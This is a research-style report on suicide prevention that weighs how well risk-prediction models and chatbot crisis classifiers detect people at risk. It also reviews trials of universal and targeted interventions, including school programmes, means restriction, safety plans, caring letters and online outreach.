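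A flag can correctly identify someone who is thinking about suicide and still be weak evidence that they will die by it. If 0.5% of the 1,500 true cases in the example died by suicide within a year, the rate among recently discharged psychiatric patients, that would be seven or eight people out of roughly 9,900 flagged users. An operator that treated each flag as a prediction of death would therefore be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The rest of the 1,500 would still be thinking about ending their lives, which is reason enough to offer them help.

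Medical researchers have tried for decades to do better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. The studies covered 35 million records, mostly from hospitals, insurers and national registries. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and specificity from 91% to 95%.

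The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers compare people who harmed themselves with people who did not. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, average sensitivity was 45% or 46%, so more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide had been in the low-risk group.

The likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 119 for detecting suicidal content in Ash's conversations. Spittal and colleagues calculated the results such ratios would give in different populations over one year. They also tried a ratio of 50, far above the algorithms' average.

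| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are right, likelihood ratio 10 | Share of flags that are right, likelihood ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

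In the first row, about 100 of every million people die by suicide in a year. An algorithm with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 45 of them and miss the other 55. It would also flag about 50,000 people who would not die by suicide that year.

The last row looks much better, but Spittal and colleagues doubt that a hospital could use it. Staff need to know who is in danger in the next few days or weeks, and the base rate is much lower over a few weeks than over a year. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for instance, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks.

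Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are not accurate enough to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment, and are no better than the older questionnaires. They recommend that every patient a hospital treats for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment for whatever is raising their risk, and follow-up care. The evidence on the algorithms' accuracy is poor, because only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. But such flaws usually make algorithms look better than they are, so the algorithms are probably no more accurate than these studies suggest.

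### The case for prediction models

Other researchers think this verdict relies on the wrong measures. Seyedsalehi and Fazel made this argument in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), a year before Spittal and colleagues published their review. Fazel helped develop two of the models he and Seyedsalehi defend.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a model should estimate a probability for each person instead of sorting people into high and low risk. Patients just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same risk, but a system with two categories may treat them very differently. Sensitivity and positive predictive value also depend on where someone puts the cut-off, so they reflect that choice as much as the model. They prefer to judge a model by how well it ranks people by risk and by its *calibration*, meaning whether about 2% of the people given a 2% risk have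 the outcome.

Their strongest argument is that a low positive predictive value for suicide, which they accept is unavoidable, may not matter if the response to a flag is harmless and has other benefits. They cite an economic study of primary care in the United States. Assuming a specificity of 95%, it estimated that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls would be worth the cost if as few as 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 0.2%.

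The first of these figures is lower than the 0.1% that Spittal and colleagues calculate for the general population. A model that they consider useless could therefore be good enough to decide who gets a phone call. They reply to the same economic study that a model with sensitivity below 50% misses more people than it finds, and that many of the people it misses could also have benefited. The economic study was a simulation, and as of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improved patient outcomes.

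In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and were more hopeful than Spittal and colleagues had been a month earlier. When researchers tested models on new groups of patients, the typical model ranked a person who had the predicted outcome above a person who did not 81% of the time, which is similar to models in other areas of medicine. Five models ranked people well and were adequately calibrated. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based".

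Their own results give critics several reasons for doubt. Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new patients, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias. Even some of the five best models overestimated the risk of suicide by a factor of two to four for the 0.5% of visits where they predicted the highest risk. An operator would want to reserve its most intensive safeguards for the users with the highest predicted risk.

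Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024), in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, reviewed 104 studies and called the predictions "good" because the average score for ranking people was about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone at the top of its list.

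In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, the 5% of US veterans with the highest predicted risk accounted for 45% of the suicides in the 180 days after a psychiatric hospital stay, yet only 1.6% of that group died by suicide in that time. Over the first seven days, the group accounted for 41% of the suicides, and 0.2% of its members died by suicide. Such a model could reasonably guide who gets an extra phone call, but it would be a very poor basis for detaining anyone.

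None of this settles what an operator could predict from chatbot conversations, which, unlike hospital codes, contain people's own words from the hours before a crisis. But an operator can respond to what a user has just said without predicting anything.

### Missed cases

An operator can find false alarms by reading flagged conversations, but to find missed cases it has to read unflagged ones too. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on other researchers' collections of conversations, they checked only the flagged replies, so they could not estimate how many risky replies the detectors had missed.

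Stamatis and colleagues looked for cases that Ash's live classifier had missed. This classifier scans users' messages and shows a banner with crisis resources. A separate model, used for the audit, picked out 800 of the 20,000 conversations, and the live classifier had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80.

The clinicians did not check the 456 conversations that the live classifier flagged, so its sensitivity remains uncertain. If all 456 were true cases, it missed 15% of the cases in the audit. If the 1% base rate from the random sample held for all 20,000 conversations, there were about 200 true cases and it missed 80 of them, or 40%. The chatbot's default behaviour made up for most of the misses, because Ash gave the user crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal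 intent.

One of Ash's users invented a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-injury, suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, because they contained nothing explicit. But the chatbot worked out what the symbols meant and offered crisis resources. A classifier that looks for explicit statements will also tend to miss people who hint, or whose meaning becomes clear only over many messages.

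OpenAI has tried to deal with this by giving ChatGPT short summaries of relevant safety context. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% with the model then in use. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These figures don't measure how many people in danger the system still misses.

Sometimes a classifier detects a message but underrates how serious it is. OpenAI said this was the usual reason ChatGPT had failed to block content it should have blocked, and that it was adjusting its thresholds. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, showed crisis alerts inconsistently even when users described specific plans for self-harm, as reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in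 high-risk cases* (2026).

Moen (2026) reports in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* that a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases with suicidal ideation. The article appears on the website of a company that sells an app. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor for people who had stated the problem openly.

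Fiction is difficult to judge, since a person may be writing a story or using one to talk about themselves. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in a crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. That evaluation measured replies, which can be poor even when the model has detected the danger. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes other research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer people to help.

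No classifier can detect people who hide their suicidal thoughts completely. They also distort the measurements, because a clinician who reads their conversations will mark them as non-cases. Ash's six out of six therefore means that the model found everyone whose distress a clinician could see in the text.

Simulated users avoid this problem because the researcher decides in advance how much danger they are in. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test with ten invented users, each with a set level of risk and a low, moderate or high tendency to disclose. The test can show whether a chatbot overlooks a high-risk user who reveals little. But a language model plays the user, and Stamatis and colleagues note that simulated users are often unrealistically agreeable.

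### The missing figures from large chatbots

No large operator appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of its crisis classifier. OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched Trusted Contact, though it conceded that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". OpenAI's reviewers can remove false alarms but can't help users the software never flagged.

When true cases are rare, a good measurement needs a large sample. Stamatis and colleagues checked a random sample of 600 conversations and found none in which a person at risk had received no crisis resources. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in 600 means the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 600, or 0.5%. On a chatbot where only 0.15% of users are true cases, a system that missed every one of them could produce the same result.

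A random sample of 600 ChatGPT users would contain about one true case. Clinicians would need to review around 67,000 users to find 100 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. At ten minutes per user, that is about 11,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. Reading the conversations would raise questions of privacy and consent, but a company with a billion users could easily afford the clinicians.

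## What trials found when everyone received the measure

A universal safeguard reaches everyone, including people in danger whom a classifier would miss, but it still has to help them. Most trials of universal measures took place in schools, where researchers can give whole year groups the same lessons and question everyone months later. However, the largest falls in suicide have followed measures that involved no teaching.

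### Three programmes in European schools

In 2015, Wasserman and colleagues published the results of Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE) in *The Lancet*. The trial included 11,110 pupils, with a median age of 15, in 168 schools across ten countries. The researchers randomly assigned each school to one of three programmes or to a control group, which saw only educational posters.

| Programme | What the school got | Odds of a suicide attempt at 12 months, relative to control | Nearest chatbot safeguard |
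|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) | Role-play, workshops and a booklet for pupils, on coping skills, depression, anxiety and suicide | 0.45 | A course in coping skills for every user |
| Question, Persuade, and Refer (QPR) | Training for staff in noticing pupils at risk and encouraging them to seek help | 0.70 (could be chance) | Default behaviour that notices distress and suggests help |
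| Screening by Professionals (ProfScreen) | Health professionals read every pupil's questionnaire and invited those above a cut-off to an assessment | 0.65 (could be chance) | A classifier followed by human outreach |

After three months, none of the programmes had made a detectable difference. After 12 months, 14 pupils (0.70%) in the YAM schools reported a new suicide attempt, compared with 34 (1.51%) in the control schools. The YAM schools also had fewer new cases of severe suicidal ideation, 15 (0.75%) against 31 (1.37%). The Mental Elf's *Suicide prevention in schools*, a review of the trial, says that 167 pupils had to take the class to prevent one attempt. The raw percentages give a lower figure of about 123.

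These results rest on only 48 attempts in the two groups, and the Mental Elf doubts that they would remain statistically significant after a full correction. The researchers compared three programmes with the control group at two follow-ups, which gave them six chances to find a difference by luck. If YAM had no effect, a difference as large as the one at 12 months would occur about 1.3% of the time, going by the trial's confidence interval. That is too high if the usual 5% limit is divided among all six comparisons (0.8%), but low enough if it is divided among only the three at 12 months (1.7%).

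The trial was also too small to detect anything less than a halving of attempts, so QPR and ProfScreen may have had smaller effects that went undetected. Only 41% of the pupils the researchers approached took part. Carli and Wasserman, two of the researchers, replied that their statistical model included all four groups at once, and that they had limited the number of tests by not comparing the programmes with one another. They attributed the low participation to the consent procedures that a trial requires, and expected far more pupils to join an ordinary school programme.

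SEYLE does not prove that universal measures beat targeted ones. The results of ProfScreen, a targeted programme, and YAM, a universal one, differed by about five pupils. The trial also could not show an effect on deaths. No participant died by suicide, and even at the US suicide rate for all ages, a group this size would have only one or two such deaths a year.

Anything a chatbot now shows to every user only weakly resembles YAM. YAM pupils spent several lessons acting out difficult situations with classmates, who could later notice if someone was struggling. A user reads a wellbeing tip alone in a few seconds. QPR is closer to a chatbot's default behaviour, since both depend on noticing distress in the course of something else. But a teacher sees a pupil every day and can walk with them to the counsellor's office, while a chatbot has only the text of the conversation. The chatbot's advantage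 is that it can apply its training in every conversation, at any hour.

### The retest in England

YAM did worse when other researchers tried it. In *School-based intervention study examining universal approaches for depressive symptoms and mental health*, Deighton, Hayes and colleagues report AWARE, a trial that randomised 153 English secondary schools with 12,166 pupils aged 13 to 14. One group of schools got YAM, another got The Guide, and the rest carried on as usual. The Guide is a six-session course in which teachers explain common mental disorders, challenge stigma and tell pupils where to find support.

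The main outcome for YAM was a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 26. Three to six months after the start, YAM pupils scored 0.13 points higher (worse) than the control group, which is no real difference. At 9 to 12 months they scored 0.44 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Pupils taught The Guide said they were more likely to seek help if they needed it, which was that trial's main outcome. By the later follow-up this effect had disappeared, and those pupils had more depressive symptoms and lower life satisfaction than the control group.

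AWARE's main measure was depressive symptoms, not suicide attempts, so it does not refute SEYLE. A class could reduce attempts while slightly worsening pupils' depressive symptoms. Many schools also never ran YAM. *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22% of the YAM pupils in one analysis had no sessions. Some schools refused because YAM does not allow school staff in the room. Symptoms seem to have improved at first among pupils who got all five sessions, but this is a statistical estimate and weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

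*Cost-effectiveness of school-based interventions for well-being* even estimates that YAM improved quality of life, with a gain at the second follow-up of 0.0055 quality-adjusted life-years, or about two days in full health. Deighton and colleagues nonetheless advise English secondary schools against both programmes until researchers know how to prevent the later harm.

An operator would avoid the schools' delivery problem because software can show the same message, whether helpful or harmful, to every user on the same day.

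The Guide is the closer parallel for a chatbot that tells all its users about helplines and encourages them to get support, though it spent six sessions describing mental disorders, which a helpline message does not do. Its results show why the choice of measure matters. An operator that judged The Guide by pupils' intentions after a few months would have called it a success, and one that judges a banner by how many people tap it could make a similar mistake.

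### Mindfulness and therapy skills for whole classes

Another approach is to teach everybody skills that help some patients in therapy. One large British test of this was MYRIAD, which randomised 85 schools with 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14. In 42 schools, teachers gave a course of mindfulness training, which teaches people to pay attention to their thoughts and feelings without reacting to them at once. The other 43 kept their usual social and emotional teaching. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, found no benefit after a year for risk of depression, for social and emotional functioning or for well-being. The differences were all 0.02 standard deviations or less. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from pupil to pupil, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.)

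A trial can find no average effect even when some pupils gained and others lost. Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022), in *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, found that pupils already at risk of mental health problems did slightly worse with mindfulness than with ordinary lessons, though the differences were too small to matter clinically. The psychiatrist David Gratzer, in his newsletter *From the Editor*, quotes a later analysis of MYRIAD which also suggests that particular groups may have benefited or been harmed despite the null average.

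WISE Teens, an Australian programme, did measurable harm. It taught a version of dialectical behaviour therapy, which clinicians developed to help people with chronic suicidal thoughts tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. Harvey, White and colleagues (2023) compared eight weekly sessions of it with ordinary lessons among 1,071 young teenagers. Straight after the course, the WISE Teens group had more depression and anxiety than the others and got on worse with their parents. Most of the differences faded over the following months, but the poorer relationships with parents lasted until the final follow-up. Pupils who practised the skills more at home did better, perhaps because the skills work with enough practice, or perhaps only because pupils who were coping well were more likely to practise.

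These programmes all took hours of class time. INSPIRE, AWARE's sister trial, is a closer match for a break reminder or a wellbeing tip, because some of its schools did five minutes of mindfulness or relaxation every school day. According to National Elf Service's *AWARE and INSPIRE*, neither exercise improved pupils' emotional difficulties overall, in a trial with 20,489 pupils. Consistent mindfulness practice was associated with fewer difficulties in secondary schools and more in primary schools, while relaxation showed the opposite pattern. Nobody predicted this, so it may well be noise. In primary schools, pupils who had more symptoms or special educational needs at the start got worse over time with the mindfulness exercises.

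INSPIRE is fairly direct evidence against expecting much from a daily breathing exercise in a chatbot. It doesn't show whether ending a four-hour conversation helps, because a break reminder, unlike these exercises, prompts the user to stop doing something that may itself be harmful.

### Small effects on very large groups

Some trials had disappointing results, but a large review of school programmes found small average benefits when it pooled results. Cuijpers (2023) quotes the pooled results in *Preventing the onset of depressive disorders in low-and middle-income countries*. The table shows these results alongside the individual trials.

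| Programme | When researchers measured it | Depressive symptoms compared with control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| School programmes, pooled | Short term | 0.17 lower |
| School programmes, pooled | Longer term | 0.10 lower |
| Mindfulness (MYRIAD) | 1 year | 0.005 higher |
| YAM (AWARE) | 3–6 months | 0.02 higher |
| YAM (AWARE) | 9–12 months | 0.08 higher |
| The Guide (AWARE) | 9–12 months | 0.09 higher |

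An effect of 0.10 is hard to notice. It means that a randomly chosen pupil who took the programme has about a 53% chance of having fewer symptoms than a randomly chosen pupil who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. Cuijpers questions whether such a difference is clinically meaningful. He also notes that the benefit often goes to participants who already had symptoms, in which case the programme works as an indirect treatment for a minority.

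Almost nothing is known about whether universal programmes prevent new cases of depression. Cuijpers and his colleagues found 50 trials on this outcome, only one of which tested a universal programme. The other 49 were in people at raised risk or with early symptoms, for whom the evidence is better. In *Debate*, Andrews and Foulkes conclude that universal school programmes are less effective than targeted ones and that it is time to move on to alternatives.

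A tiny harm to each person can add up, just as Rose would say a tiny benefit can. National Elf Service describes a simulation by Foulkes and colleagues in which a programme makes pupils worse by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect AWARE found. In an average secondary school, 22 more pupils would cross the threshold for an emotional disorder. Across all UK state schools, 62,765 more would.

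The same arithmetic applies to chatbots on a much larger scale. Suppose a message to a billion users worsened their mood by a thousandth of a standard deviation, a hundredth of the effect in the simulation, and that 10% of users were already above some cut-off for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 175,000 more people would cross the cut-off. A message that improved mood by the same amount would bring about as many back below it. No user would notice either change, and a trial with a few thousand participants would be too small to detect it. An operator therefore can't assume that a message is harmless because its effect on each user is small.

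Pupils rarely have a real chance to opt out of a lesson, and National Elf Service treats this as an ethical problem when the lesson may hurt some of them. Chatbot users can leave, but they don't choose whether to see a message the operator shows everyone.

### Why a lesson might make people feel worse

Deighton and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in depressive symptoms. The first is that pupils who learn about mental disorders become better at recognising and reporting their own problems. In that case, the lessons changed what pupils reported but did them no harm. The second is that the lessons encouraged rumination (going over the same worries again and again) and led pupils to label themselves as ill. A teenager might begin to think of a bad fortnight as depression, watch for further signs, and feel worse.

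The trial can't show which of the two explanations is right, but its other results give some evidence. Life satisfaction fell among pupils who took The Guide, the course with more teaching about disorders, and better reporting of symptoms would not obviously cause that. Deighton and colleagues report no such fall for YAM. That and YAM's small gain in quality of life fit better with a change in reporting.

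A third possibility is that the lesson made pupils aware of a problem and they then found no one to help with it. Deighton and colleagues suggest this may be why YAM raised depressive symptoms at the first follow-up in schools that had never run a universal mental health programme. The finding was exploratory and came from one of many subgroups they examined. If this explanation is right, the same message could help people in a country with a well-staffed crisis line and harm them in a country without one.

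These results don't show that mentioning suicide gives people the idea. YAM discussed suicide openly, and SEYLE found fewer suicide attempts in the schools that received the programme.

The closest chatbot equivalent to these lessons is a message that invites every user to examine their mood or lists the symptoms of depression. One such message requires far less introspection than a six-session course, but it can start a conversation about what might be wrong that lasts as long as the user likes. If rumination is the mechanism, the message could therefore have a larger effect than its length suggests. A model that readily describes ordinary sadness in clinical terms by default would also label far more people than any school could.

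### Restricting access to means

The best population-level evidence in suicide prevention concerns *means restriction*, which makes a method less available or less dangerous for everyone. Yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693 between 1963 and 1975, as a common household product became much less dangerous. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) point out that suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time. Sri Lanka banned the most dangerous products of one kind in several stages, and its suicide rate fell by about 70% over two decades (Knipe, Gunnell and Eddleston, 2017).

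These are comparisons of a country before and after a change, so other causes may have contributed. But the falls are very large, and no school programme has shown an effect on deaths.

Some people who can't use one method will use another, and this *substitution* is the obvious objection to restricting methods. Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of physical changes at places where people had repeatedly died by suicide. Deaths at those places fell by 86%. Deaths by the same method at nearby places rose by 44%, but from a lower number, so deaths by that method across the whole city still fell by 28%. The British and Sri Lankan figures count suicides by every method, so they already include any substitution.

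When a dangerous method is out of reach, not everyone switches to another, partly because a suicidal crisis often passes. In the Swedish study of people admitted to hospital after an attempt, about 88% had not died by suicide 21 to 31 years later. Someone who gets through the worst hours because they can't reach a dangerous method therefore has a good chance of never dying by suicide. A less dangerous method also leaves more time for the person to be rescued or change their mind.

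Means restriction doesn't require flagging anyone, so it protects people who have told no one, those a clinician would rate as low-risk, and those whose crisis began an hour ago. It also places little burden on everyone else if a safer product works as well.

A chatbot's refusal to give anyone information about suicide methods resembles a ban on a product, because it applies whatever the user's state of mind. The operator doesn't have to decide whether a person who says they are writing a novel is telling the truth. Unlike a national ban, however, one operator's refusal leaves the method itself available, and the user may find the same information through a search engine or another company's chatbot.

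A chatbot's refusal to describe suicide methods can still be useful when the information is available online. Searching takes time and effort, and may lead the person to a page with a helpline on it. Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and fit its answer to the person's circumstances, so its answer could be more dangerous than what is already online. Nobody appears to have measured whether such refusals prevent deaths, and the size of the effects in Britain and Sri Lanka can't be used to estimate how many they might prevent.

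### What makes a universal measure work

How much a measure demands of people seems to matter a great deal. Sri Lanka allows an unusually clean comparison, because researchers there also tested a form of means restriction that depended on households. Pearson and colleagues (2017) randomised 180 villages and gave families in half of them a lockable container for the kind of product that the national bans covered. The containers made no clear difference to self-harm with those products. A container works only if somebody locks it every time and keeps the key away from the person in danger, whereas a ban requires nothing of the family. Most school courses also depend on the people they are meant to help, because teenagers have to practise what they learned.

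Some school programmes avoid this by changing the pupils' surroundings. Hill, Steeger and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention*, followed up children from Seattle primary schools whose teachers had trained in classroom management and whose parents could attend workshops. The children learned some social skills, but the programme aimed to prevent drug use and delinquency and did not address suicide. Between the ages of 21 and 39, the 156 people who had taken part were less likely than 220 others to have had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. Most of the cases were of suicidal thoughts, and the groups were not fully randomised, so the result is only promising. The children also received the programme for an average of four years, which a brief message could not replicate.

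A single successful trial is weak evidence, even if it is well designed. According to Hill and colleagues, the Good Behavior Game, which teachers use to manage disruptive classes, seemed to reduce later suicide attempts in one group of children but had a smaller effect, possibly none, in the next. Sources of Strength, a programme that works through pupils' social networks, had no significant effect in its first trial, but a second trial in 22 schools found fewer attempts. In a repeat trial, Signs of Suicide, which teaches pupils to treat warning signs as an emergency, reduced reported attempts over three months but not suicidal thoughts or planning. Together, the trials are more encouraging than AWARE alone. In pooled results from 329 schools with 33,155 adolescents, suicide prevention programmes reduced the odds of an attempt by about 28% and of suicidal ideation by about 15%.

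Nearly all of this evidence is about teenagers, and most chatbot users are adults. Sparks and colleagues found few tested universal programmes for adults. One is Wingman-Connect, which trains US Air Force personnel in groups to support one another and manage stress. An older Air Force programme, which Sparks and colleagues class as selective because service members are at raised risk, combined education, community services and the involvement of commanders. Suicides fell once the programme was fully in place in the 1990s, but there was no control group, and the rate has recently risen again. Unlike a chatbot operator, the Air Force could change the place where people lived and worked, and could provide the help it told them to seek.

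A chatbot operator controls much less of its users' lives. It can come closest to changing their surroundings by changing the model's default behaviour or what it refuses to explain. Tips and reminders are easier to add and to show to a regulator, but they depend on the user's effort, as the lockable containers did.

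## What trials found when only people at risk received the measure

Even a correct flag helps a user only if a useful response follows. Hospitals and health systems have tested several responses, mostly with patients who had attempted suicide or told a clinician about suicidal thoughts. Suicide attempts are common enough in these groups for fairly small studies to detect a change. In one group of emergency patients, nearly a quarter attempted suicide within a year, compared with about 1.5% of pupils in the control schools of the SEYLE trial.

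### Screening with and without help afterwards

The ED-SAFE study enrolled 1,376 adults at eight US emergency departments who had attempted suicide or actively thought about it in the previous week (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*). Each department went through three phases, with new patients in each. Staff first treated patients as usual, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally kept the screening and added help for those at risk.

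The help included a second risk assessment by the doctor and a *safety plan*, a written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Over the next year, advisers, most of them psychologists, phoned each patient up to seven times for 10 to 20 minutes. They discussed the patient's risks, goals and getting treatment, and could also call a relative or friend the patient had named.

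| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Screening alone | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening plus help | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference. In the phase with added help, about one fewer person attempted suicide for every 22 patients, and there were 30% fewer attempts per patient.

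Researchers in the screening study recruited only patients whose medical records already showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they couldn't measure any benefit to people whom only the screening would have found. The study suggests that better detection achieves little for patients whom staff already know to be at risk if their care stays the same. If a chatbot operator buys a more accurate classifier but shows the same banner, any benefit would probably come only from newly detected users.

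The evidence for the added help is encouraging but not conclusive. ED-SAFE compared different periods instead of randomising patients, and the simple difference in how many people attempted suicide could be due to chance. The difference became clearer after Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. Delivery was also poor. Doctors documented the standard second assessment for only 17 patients. About 61% of patients completed at least one call, and just 37% of those who completed the first call said they had received a written safety plan. The advisers left messages and sent letters to the people they couldn't reach, and Miller and colleagues think these expressions of concern may have helped too.

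The calls required a team of ten advisers with weekly supervision. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the programme as promising and cost-effective but hard to sustain without research support.

### Safety plans, phone calls and letters

A simpler package seems to work about as well. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. At some hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with the patient and then phoned at least twice, starting within 72 hours of discharge. Over six months, about 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% at hospitals that gave usual care. Patients who received the plan and calls were also about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment.

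Stanley and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2018), point out that this reduction is about the same as in studies of costlier therapies. However, the patients were not randomised, and comparing results across separate studies gives much weaker evidence than testing two treatments side by side. Sparks and colleagues describe the effects of suicide interventions in general as small, with no type of treatment clearly better than another.

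Stanley and colleagues tested a safety plan together with phone calls from a person who knew what was in it. A chatbot can help someone write a plan that might be just as good, but their result doesn't show what a plan would do without the calls.

Caring messages take even less effort from patients and staff. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto tested them with 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal crisis and had then refused or abandoned further treatment. Half received short letters over five years, usually from the person who had interviewed them in hospital. The letters expressed concern and contained no requests. Motto and Bostrom (2001) reported that over the first two years about 1.8% of the people who got letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of the others, but that the gap then narrowed.

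This is a rare randomised result on deaths, but it rests on only about two dozen deaths, and later trials have been less consistent. Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of letters, postcards, phone calls and similar contacts, and found no clear reduction in the number of people who harmed themselves again, but fewer repeat episodes in total. Skopp and colleagues (2023) found fewer suicide attempts after one year but no clear effect on deaths.

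The largest test involved more than 102,000 people who had called the Veterans Crisis Line. Earlier research had found the calls helpful, but callers seemed to remain at risk for at least a year, according to University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*. Everyone in the trial was due to receive letters, signed by either a counsellor or another veteran, so any comparison with people who got none was not randomised. The letters were associated with more use of health care but not with fewer suicide attempts.

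An operator could send similar messages to flagged users for almost nothing. But Motto's patients received letters from someone they had met, and an automated message would lack that relationship even if it copied the wording.

### A large trial of online outreach

One of the two programmes tested in the trial most relevant to cheap digital outreach appears to have done harm. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, randomised 18,882 adult outpatients in four US health systems. On a standard depression questionnaire, all had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days. False alarms were not much of a problem because the patients had reported the thoughts themselves.

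Software picked out eligible patients from their medical records and assigned them to one of three groups straight away, whether or not they wanted help. The usual-care group heard nothing about the study. Everyone else was due to get an online message that expressed concern and offered one of two programmes for up to 12 months, in addition to their ordinary treatment:

- In *care management*, a care manager regularly checked the patient's suicide risk, recommended suitable follow-up care and told the patient's clinicians about it. Most contact was by online message, with phone calls as a backup and closer follow-up for people at high risk.
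- In *skills training*, a website taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, acting against an unhelpful urge, and slow breathing. It used short videos and practice sheets, and a coach sent encouragement and reminders.

In Simon and Shortreed's *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (2021), people who didn't reply to the invitation got a reminder after three days, and the team repeated the invitation four and eight weeks later. Fewer than 40% ever took part in either programme, and about two-thirds of those who tried the skills training stopped within three months.

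| Group | Patients analysed | Ever took part | Took part beyond 9 months | Self-harm within 18 months, including deaths | Risk relative to usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | – | – | 162 (3.1%) | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 17% | 172 (3.3%) | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 39% | 2% | 206 (3.9%) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

The brackets in the last column give the range of effects that fit the data, adjusted for the two comparisons. Care management may have helped moderately, harmed moderately or made no difference. Skills training raised the risk of self-harm by an estimated 29%, or about one extra person harming themselves for every 120 offered the programme.

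The harm was hard to see while the trial was running. A safety board met three times a year, but an ethics committee had barred it from using the outcomes of people who refused a programme. Those people had the lowest risk, so leaving them out made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. At the board's last review, the data showed a signal of increased risk. When statisticians added the people who had refused, the signal fell below the agreed threshold, and the board let the trial continue. The increase appeared again in the final results.

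Without the usual-care group, probably nobody would have noticed the self-harm rate of 3.9%. That rate is unremarkable among people with frequent suicidal thoughts, and Simon and Shortreed had assumed 3.75% when they planned the trial.

### Why the skills training may have done harm

The increase could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with an increase as small as 2%. Or the programme may have changed what hospitals recorded, because people with a coach might have been more willing to seek care after harming themselves or to admit that an injury was deliberate. In a planned check for this, Simon and Shortreed counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay. Those cases are harder to leave unrecorded, so a difference caused by recording should shrink. The estimated increase was 34%, slightly larger than before, though with fewer cases this result could also be due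 to chance.

The programme doesn't seem to have displaced other treatment either. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports that all three groups used other mental health services to a similar extent.

Simon and colleagues suggest that some patients were dissatisfied with such limited help and became "more discouraged". A person who has thought about suicide for months may finally try a programme, find a breathing exercise, and conclude that nothing will help. The timing fits this explanation. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), risk in both programmes was highest among people who started but stopped within three months, and lowest among those who refused outright.

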